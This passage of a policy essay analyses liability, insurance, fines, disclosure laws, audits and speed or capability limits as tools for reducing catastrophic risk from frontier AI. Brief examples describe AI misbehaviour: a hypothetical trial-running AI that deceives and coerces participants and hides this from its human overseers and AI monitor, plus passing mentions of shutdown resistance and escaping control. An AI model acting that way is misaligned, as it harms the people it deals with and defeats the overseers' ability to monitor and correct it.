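The American nuclear industry shows that competitors, or at least companies in the same business, can hold one another to a standard. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year the utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect every plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) takes its title from the utilities' motive. Another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and close even well-run plants, so every utility had a stake in how safely the worst one ran its plants.

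The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its reports confidential, which made it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes. It graded each plant and showed the chief executives of all the utilities how they compared when they met, and none of them wanted the worst grade. The industry's mutual insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums, so utilities paid more for insurance if their grades were bad.

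Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees concludes that the industry's self-policing depended on the regulator's power to close a plant that ignored INPO.

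A catastrophe at one AI company would likewise threaten the others. But most electric utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers to other utilities when they shut a plant for repairs. They could also share a safer way to run a pump without giving up a competitive advantage. An AI company that pauses may lose customers within weeks, and disclosing the details that would show it is being careful can help a rival go faster. Above all, no American agency had power over frontier models comparable to the nuclear regulator's power over reactors, so a company that ignored its peers under the accord would have had no reason to fear a closure order.

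### Self-regulation to forestall law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to prevent a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People who want a law have to organise, lobby and follow the details, which is expensive. Companies can therefore improve their conduct just enough that pursuing a law is no longer worth the expense.

Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 100 and a campaign for it would cost 40. If companies voluntarily provide benefits of 60, the law would add only 40, so campaigners have nothing to gain by continuing. The companies provide less than the law would require, but the public is no worse off because it saves the cost of the campaign. If a government hostile to the law raises the cost of the campaign to 80, the companies need to offer only 20. Voluntary measures should therefore be strongest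 when a law looks likely. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals, where releases fell more in states with more members of conservation groups.

Each company would also like the others to do the work of earning the good reputation that keeps a law away. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry set up after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the time, the programme had no real penalties for members that broke its rules. King and Lenox found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme, possibly because poor performers joined to share in its reputation. The White House accord, which also has no penalties, could attract companies for the same reason.

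The events of 2026 fit the theory in part. In February, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, citing an anti-regulatory political climate as one reason. The accord came in September, after months of incidents and public alarm, and VandeHei and Allen found at the start of December that no new laws or real enforcement had followed. By then, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made legislation more likely, and Anthropic was announcing stronger voluntary steps. But Amodei presents those steps as a start on a law he wants Congress to pass, not as a way to forestall one. Earlier voluntary frameworks also served partly as drafts for legislation. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish documents much like those they first wrote voluntarily.

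Voluntary commitments that forestall a law do more harm if a crunch period is coming. When a chemical company breaks a voluntary promise, campaigners can go back to demanding a law, though there is some extra pollution in the meantime. An AI company could rewrite its promise within hours, and the most dangerous months might be over before a legislature held its first hearing on a law.

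## Liability, insurance and fines

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, whatever it has promised. Courts can make it pay under tort law, which lets injured people claim money from whoever wronged them. Governments can fine companies that break safety rules, and insurers can charge more for riskier conduct. All three make companies pay for dangers they would otherwise ignore, but the amounts can be far too low for the kind of catastrophe people fear in a crunch period.

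### When a precaution pays

Suppose a company's coding agent has a 2 percent chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage to other firms' computers, and a monitoring system would cut the chance to 1 percent. If the company always has to pay for the damage, the system saves it an expected $10 million a year. The company will buy the system for $6 million a year but not for $12 million. In general, a company takes a precaution if

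cost < fall in the probability of harm × payment the company expects to make if the harm happens

If a company had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would spend $6 million on a safety system that prevents $10 million in harm, but it would not spend $12 million. This is also the best choice for society, because the system is worth buying only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. But if only half of the victims sued, the system would save the company just $5 million, and the company would no longer spend $6 million on it.

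Suppose a model has a 0.2 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $10 billion of expected harm. No AI company could pay $10 trillion. If the most a company could lose were the $132 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only $132 million. Shareholders would also lose the business. If they valued it at $1 trillion, the safeguard would be worth $1 billion to them, a tenth of its value to society.

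Once a potential disaster would do more damage than a company's assets could cover, liability gives the company no extra reason to guard against a larger one. It also gives the company no reason to take a precaution that would shrink the damage from $10 trillion to $2 trillion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

### Liability or safety rules

The economist Steven Shavell worked out when courts control risk better than regulators do. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, builds the first three into a model. A company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

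x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society would want it to minimise x + p(x)h instead. The company therefore spends too little if victims might not sue or if the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator can simply order a level of care, but it doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

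In a hypothetical industry that illustrates the trade-off, half of the companies could each do $16 million of harm and the other half could each do $144 million. A company that spends x million dollars on care has a 1/(1 + x) probability of an accident. Every company can pay for the full harm if victims sue.

| | Spending on care, low-harm company ($ million) | Spending on care, high-harm company ($ million) | Average cost of care plus expected harm ($ million) |
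|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 3 | 11 | 15.0 |
| Regulation alone | 7.9 | 7.9 | 16.9 |
| Liability alone, victims sue 56% of the time | 2 | 8 | 15.7 |
| Liability plus a required minimum of $3 million | 3 | 8 | 15.5 |
| Liability alone, victims sue 25% of the time | 1 | 5 | 19.0 |

Liability works better than regulation when victims sue fairly often, because it leads more dangerous companies to take more care. Combining liability with a modest legal minimum works even better. When victims rarely sue, the single standard of $7.9 million is best, and adding liability doesn't improve the result. Shavell finds the same pattern in general, and limited company assets have the same effect as a low chance of a suit.

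AI companies know much more about their own models than any government agency does, which favours liability over regulation. But a company may underestimate the danger. In an extension of Shavell's model, such a company takes too little care even if it could pay for all the harm it caused, and a regulator with better information can correct the mistake. A government might be better informed if, for example, it had seen incident reports from every developer or had intelligence about foreign hackers.

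How likely an AI company is to be sued depends on the kind of harm. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, there is a transcript, and the victim knows which company made the chatbot. A firm attacked by AI agents may not know whose they were. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and a victim without OpenAI's records might never have done so. Victims of an engineered pathogen would find it even harder to prove which model, if any, had helped create it.

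Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts mostly act after something has gone wrong, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. Liability can therefore provide much of the incentive to prevent ordinary accidents. But a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for and leave no one able to sue, so preventing one requires rules that apply beforehand.

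### Paying for carelessness or for harm

Under negligence law, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* says both standards have existed for centuries. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of someone who blasts with dynamite and someone who keeps a pet tiger. Both must compensate anyone they injure, because these activities are unusual and stay dangerous however careful people are. Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category.

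Strict liability gives companies more reason than negligence does to adopt new safety methods. If the $6 million monitoring system is so new that no court would expect a company to have it, a company facing only negligence claims has no legal reason to buy it. Under strict liability, buying it would still save the company $10 million. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this a decisive advantage because there is no established method yet for making very capable AI safe. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding how much care was reasonable in a highly technical field.

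According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts judge negligence by what practice would have been reasonable, even if it wasn't common in the industry. A company therefore can't excuse itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Courts may also give weight to voluntary standards, so a safety framework with no penalties could still help a victim win a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would keep negligence but extend it. One change would borrow product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. Another would let people recover economic or emotional losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

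Amodei prefers fault-based liability. In the passage quoted by thezvi, he writes that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault. He doesn't want compliance with AI legislation to protect a company from lawsuits, and he denies that liability alone can ensure safety. His position partly suits Anthropic, since a company with a reputation for care would owe nothing for a disaster that reasonable care could not have prevented. But he also turns down protection from lawsuits that would be very valuable to the company.

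Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes reduce penalties and sometimes prevent suits altogether. Courts make mistakes, so even careful companies face unpredictable judgments, and some will avoid useful work as a result. The proposal makes sense where regulators know roughly what is safe, but at the AI frontier they don't, and full protection from suits would remove the reason to do more than the standard requires.

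Critics of liability also worry about innovation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that liability could end the software industry's dynamism, and notes that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media all received liability waivers. Weil replies that strict liability should stop only activities whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI's wider benefits directly instead of letting developers ignore the harm.

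### Charging for near misses

Since no court could collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. A defendant pays these on top of compensation for the harm. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

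The proposal would require a change in the law. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are large multiples of the compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in the example. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but he would prefer that legislators do it, because companies need to know in advance what they will owe.

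Someone would also have to estimate the 0.2 percent, and two honest experts' estimates could differ tenfold. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and before they have seen the system fail. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a company still might owe $2 billion or $20 billion depending on which expert the jury believes.

Near misses may also be too rare. If only one in ten deployments like the one in the example led to a lawsuit, the company would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court could multiply the award by ten to make up for this, but the company might not be able to pay $20 billion. Worse catastrophes run into the same limit. At $100 trillion of harm, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a 0.2 percent risk would justify damages of $200 billion, which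 is more than Anthropic's cash. The proposal therefore suits risks whose expected cost a company can pay, even if it could never pay for the disaster itself.

A further objection, from the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, is that companies might prevent the small accidents that reveal a risk but do nothing to make a catastrophe less likely. For instance, they could train the trial-running system never to lie to patients without changing what it would do if it controlled a data centre. Weil accepts that this could happen, and proposes making the award depend on how closely the small harm and the catastrophe are linked, so that a company saves most by reducing both. Large awards would also give companies a reason to settle near misses quietly.

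Even perfect damages would not cover the harm a company does by making its rivals hurry. Weil imagines that Meta openly releases a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI responds by taking less care, and its next system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible. In Gan's model, companies that fully account for the danger from their own research still face a 33 percent probability of catastrophe, because they still want the speed prize. Weil was replying to a Lawfare article by Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives.

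### Lawsuits and bills in 2025 and 2026

So far, lawsuits have mostly concerned harms with identifiable victims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. A mother had sued the maker of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. That August, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The prospect of a jury trial gives developers a reason to test how their products respond to vulnerable users, even though the Florida ruling didn't decide whether the company was at fault.

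The largest payment came from a copyright case. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle claims over pirated books. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance didn't cover the full amount. The settlement shows that courts can already impose large costs on a frontier company, though this case concerned how Anthropic obtained its training data, not the safety of its models.

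Late in 2026 plaintiffs also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop them from developing AI, according to a headline in the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. An order to stop would not depend on anyone's ability to pay, but judges would have to issue it before the feared harm had happened.

Legislators disagreed about whether to widen or narrow liability. In the US Senate in 2025, the AI LEAD Act would have let people sue over AI systems as defective products, while the RISE Act would have protected some developers that published technical details of their models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a later Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to override state AI laws. Most American tort law is state law, so a federal override broad enough to reach it could remove more liability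 than a new duty of care would add. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability for ordinary harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault-based AI claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

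### A European fine against an extra month of sales

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 3 percent, which equals about 11 days of that year's sales.

Would such a fine stop a company from breaking the rules to release a model a month early? Anthropic's accounts allow a rough comparison, on these assumptions:

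- Anthropic earns $5.6 billion a month, its average for July to September 2026.
- Releasing a month early brings forward one month of growth. Revenue rose 45 percent over that quarter, or about 13 percent a month.
- Half of the extra revenue is left after the cost of serving customers.
- The early release has no lasting effect on market share.

The company would then gain about $740 million in revenue and $370 million in profit. A fine imposed in 2026 would be at most 3 percent of 2025 revenue, which Financial Express puts at $4.59 billion. The maximum fine would therefore be $138 million, and the company would still be better off if it were sure to pay it. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum fine $1.5 billion. The expected fine would then exceed the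 profit if the company thought it had more than about a 25 percent chance of paying the maximum.

These results depend heavily on growth. At the second quarter's pace of about 35 percent a month, releasing early would be worth nearly $1 billion in profit, and the chance of a maximum fine would have to be about two in three to deter it. The calculation attributes all growth to new models, which probably overstates the gain, but it also ignores any permanent lead. In the earlier dollar example, a month's head start was worth $5 billion, more than three times the larger fine. A fine based on last year's sales is least effective at deterring a company whose revenue or prospects are rising very fast, as they would be in a crunch period.

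The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. Losing several months of European sales could easily cost a company more than the fine, so this power may be the greater deterrent.

### Paying before the harm

A court award deters a company only if the company expects that, after the disaster, courts will still function, they will rule against it, and it will be able to pay. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that courts will still function and, if they do, a 50 percent chance that the victims will win. If it also expects to pay in five years and earns 15 percent a year on its money, a $100 billion award counts for only about $12 billion in its plans today. During Gan's 18-month takeoff, the company might expect that by the time of a judgment it will be either too rich to care or beyond the reach of any court.

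A tax on risky activity would avoid the wait. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) finds that the best combination imposes full liability and adds a tax only to make up for harms that nobody would sue over. But the state would have to calculate the expected harm in advance. Weil thinks this is feasible for a ton of carbon dioxide but very difficult for a particular decision at an AI company.

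Insurance leaves that calculation to an insurer, which loses money if it gets the answer wrong. If an insurer agreed to cover up to $50 billion of harm and put the chance of a loss that large at 0.2 percent a year, it would have to charge at least $100 million a year. A developer that persuaded the insurer it had halved the risk could save $50 million a year, starting before any accident. The insurer would have to keep checking, because an insured developer has less to lose from carelessness. The nuclear industry's insurer could rely on inspectors' grades for this, but AI insurers have nothing as well established.

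Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required coverage rising as models gain more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough capital to cover the risk itself, could not deploy the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues instead draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears losses above the limit. Weil objects that a limit removes the incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

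Few insurers are ready to sell the coverage his proposal would need. In its prospectus, quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could not either. Many insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

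Insurers have begun to sell AI policies, but these have gaps too. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models. The National Law Review compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and later built a separate market for them. But cyber insurers had years of claims to learn from, and nobody has claims data on an AI catastrophe.

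Because insurance is scarce, Weil's requirement would be much stricter than it sounds. If nobody would insure a model at the required level, only companies with enormous reserves could deploy it, and if the requirement were large enough, nobody could. That would amount to a ban based on insurers' judgment of the risk. A lower requirement of, say, $50 billion would be easier to meet, but the insurer would have no reason to care whether a disaster cost $50 billion or $10 trillion.

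An insurance requirement that began only when a company sold a model would also leave out internal use during a crunch period. To price that risk, the law would have to require cover before internal use began, and the insurer would have to review the premium each time the company built a more capable model.

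## Common rules on disclosure, audits and speed

A law can require all competitors to take precautions before any harm happens. A company that delays alone loses ground to its rivals, but if a law makes all of them delay, their order stays the same and each loses only some interest. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this argument for common standards and cited what they had lost by pausing in September.

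A common rule still has to be enforced, because a company could profit by secretly breaking it. Suppose the three companies in the earlier dollar example all keep to the pace that is best for them jointly. If one secretly finishes a month early, it gains $5 billion in expected prize money and $0.5 billion in interest, while its share of the added danger costs it only about $0.2 billion. It would therefore obey only if it expected to lose more than $5 billion for each month gained by cheating.

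Companies also keep competing on whatever the rule doesn't cover. For example, they can still cut testing under a law that only requires reports, or rush development under one that requires tests but doesn't limit speed.

### What companies have to publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

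- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger

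The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act requires similar documents and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

Customers, job applicants, journalists and rivals can read the published documents, though companies may black out trade secrets. The summaries on internal use go only to the state, so rivals can't use them to check whether a company is holding back. They may also come too late, since three months is as long as the most dangerous part of Gan's takeoff.

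SB 53 makes a company's published framework legally binding, but the company writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, since each additional promise exposes them to more penalties. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will give the state one document and use another "for real" if necessary. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He still finds the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI valuable, because they often reveal facts that are alarming or that embarrass the companies.

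### Tests and audits

The European Union's AI Act requires safety work as well as documents. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, while providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's power to enforce the duties began in August 2026.

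The Act sets no passing mark for models. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, observes that Europe's standards bodies have repeatedly fallen behind in writing technical standards for AI. A standard that nobody can define precisely may delay a model's release instead of testing its quality. The Act's duties apply to models placed on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only for its own research could fall outside them.

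Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) describes two laws on auditors that California passed in September 2026. SB 813 tells a state agency to write criteria for recognising independent organisations that can assess AI risks, but doesn't require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence, record-keeping and reporting. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. California is therefore preparing a supply of auditors before requiring frontier companies to use them.

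| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | A required standard of safety, power to block a model, any limit on speed |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (EU) | In force, with more time for older models | A fixed pass mark, any limit on speed |
| SB 813 (California) | Enacted | A duty to hire an auditor |
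| AB 1405 (California) | Enacted, with registration compulsory from 2029 | A general duty on frontier companies to undergo audits |

No federal law yet imposes comparable duties on American companies. According to Common Dreams (2026), Amodei's proposals for such a law include independent tests and a government power to block models that testers find unsafe. The leading companies already use outside testers, so a law that required tests without a power to block models might change little there.

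### Why audits alone leave the race running

Gan estimates what audits could achieve if they made every company do more safety research but left its speed alone. The first row of this table is his usual race:

| Computing power for safety (%) | Computing power for capability research in a race (%) | Probability of catastrophe in a race (%) | Probability if a common rule also sets the pace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
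| 5 | 50 | 75 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 53.6 | 4.1 |

When safety research rises from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the companies raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, because the extra safety knowledge makes each further month of delay less valuable while the reward for finishing early stays the same. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, Gan's formulas would put the probability of catastrophe at about 46 percent. Speeding up cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk that the extra safety research would otherwise have brought.

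The response is probably exaggerated, because the companies in the model use 25 percent of their computing power for safety and 75 percent for capability research. That leaves none for serving customers, and real companies would need the revenue. The model also leaves out how well auditors do their work. Still, it shows why making the White House Accord's audits compulsory would not be enough to stop a race, since each company could still choose its own speed.

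An auditor who can block training or release has more influence than one who can't, because a company that doesn't pass the audit has to wait. Whether such audits slow the industry depends on how hard they are to pass and whether companies must pass them before using a model internally.

### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei wants the law to limit speed directly. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

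An invented example shows how much such a wait might achieve. A company needs six months to build its first new model with the tools it already has. Each new model then doubles the speed of research once the company may use it, and until then researchers carry on with the best model allowed. The company finishes its models after this many months:

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
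| First model | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second model | 9.0 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Third model | 10.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Fourth model | 11.3 | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| Fifth model | 11.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The 90-day wait almost doubles the time from the first model to the fifth, from 5.6 months to 10.5. The 14-day wait adds less than a month, and neither wait stops the acceleration. Even with the 90-day wait, the company builds its fourth and fifth models in six weeks each and finishes both before it may use the third for research. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, similarly told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams.

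Legislators could make the wait more effective by requiring the company to pass a safety test before it ends. They would also have to define what counts as a new model, because a company could otherwise keep improving an old one in small steps and claim that the wait never began.

### Limits on capability

OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable a model may become, regardless of how fast a company gets there. In an essay on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree on common limits and to stay below them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not specify a first limit or a date. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports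 that, in their version, the limits would rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. The first limit would concern whether people can still monitor a model reliably.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

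exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. Developers can calculate perplexity throughout training, so they could tell that a model was approaching a limit before they finished it.

Perplexity would be a poor limit by itself. Reinforcement learning or more time to work on each problem can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A perplexity score also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into pieces, so companies would need to use the same test. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, and those would probably have to be the main check once companies had a reason to stay just under the perplexity limit.

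Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Companies couldn't raise this limit on capabilities by showing better safeguards, so the bill gives them less reason to develop safeguards than OpenAI's proposal does.

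### Making companies prove that a model is safe

A safety case is an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Futures Project proposes a government cap on risk that would rely on this kind of evidence, with independent assessors estimating how much risk each company is taking. The project puts the probability of catastrophe under such a cap at 40 percent. That figure is a judgment, so it can't be compared directly with Gan's 53.6 percent for audits without a limit on speed.

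Unlike a minimum safety budget, a cap on risk turns the reward for speed into a reason to invest in safety research. A company at the cap can go faster only if it first makes its models safer, so a company that finds a better safeguard gains an advantage over its rivals.

In an essay described by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one at a time is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They expect companies to continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval." A strict regulator could respond to this uncertainty by refusing approval, since the company has to prove its model is safe. But refusing every company would amount to a ban, and the regulator would face strong pressure to accept weaker evidence.

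### When a weak rule lowers safety

A safety rule can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The provider decides how safe to make the model, and the specialist then decides how much safety to add.

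Suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety, that the two companies divide it equally, and that each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Rule | Safety when the provider finishes | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
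| Provider must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this example, a minimum of 0.40 lowers safety, even though the companies would reach 0.50 without it. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.40 alone if necessary, so it stops investing in safety. The same is true of every minimum between 0.375 and 0.50. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of their model, for any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum lowers safety.

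Rules that bind both companies double safety and raise both profits. An informal promise couldn't achieve this, because without the law neither company could rely on the other. If the provider went first and reached 0.50, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, and the provider's profit would fall to 0.125.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring. In his analysis, a minimum never reduces safety investment, whether it applies to the provider or to the firms that adapt its model. He attributes the difference partly to bargaining and competition, which he thinks Laufer and colleagues don't model directly. But they do let the two companies bargain over revenue, so their assumption about costs is probably more important. In their model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so a provider that does little lowers the final result unless a rule makes up the difference. In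 Tsoy's model, firms pay the same price for every piece of safety data, so they top up a careless provider's work to the level they wanted anyway, and a minimum below that level has no effect.

Neither paper specifically covers catastrophic risk. A travel agency can't secure a provider's model weights or find out whether the provider's next model would resist shutdown, so a rule on the agency would do little about such dangers under either set of assumptions. SB 53 and the EU's general-purpose rules avoid this problem by putting duties on the developer. Tsoy warns, though, that very strict rules could drive providers out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI.

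### Quality standards and compulsory delays

Qi compares a minimum standard with a compulsory delay. In his model, two companies each choose when to release a product that gets better and safer the longer they work on it. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), the first company gets 60 percent of the market, and both discount future profits at 10 percent a year. A company without a rival would release after 29 months, at 91 percent of perfect quality, while two rivals would release after less than nine months, at 51 percent.

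If the law required 80 percent, both would have to work for about 19 months and neither could jump ahead. Qi finds that a well-chosen standard produces the best result for society, while the harm from delay under one that is too strict outweighs the gain in safety. This result assumes that further development always makes a model safer. At the frontier, a more capable model may also be better at escaping control, so a standard would have to measure safety separately from capability.

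Qi also claims that compulsory delays backfire. He assumes a company must freeze its model when it announces the model is ready, then wait before releasing it. He expects that a three-month wait would lead the companies in the example to announce three months earlier, with quality at only 37 percent, and release on the same date as before.

This conclusion doesn't seem to follow from Qi's profit formula. The wait reduces the present value of every possible release by the same proportion, whether a company announces first or second, so it gives neither company a reason to announce earlier. They would finish the same models at the same time and release them three months later. His result could still hold if a company had to meet a fixed release date, such as one promised to a large customer, and counted backwards from it.

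Amodei's waiting period is less open to this objection because the company can keep fixing the model and using it for safety research during the wait. Companies could still try to start the wait early by declaring an unfinished model complete. A regulator could prevent this by restarting the wait after any substantial change.

### Changing the price of computing power

A government could also influence companies without telling them how to behave, for example by taxing computing power or subsidising some developers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s depend on the amounts X that a company spends on each:

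p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α / p^θ

Here s is the odds that the company avoids a disaster, A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how much more computing power helps. The exponent θ shows how quickly safety becomes harder as performance rises. For identical companies, Jensen and colleagues find that dearer computing power makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

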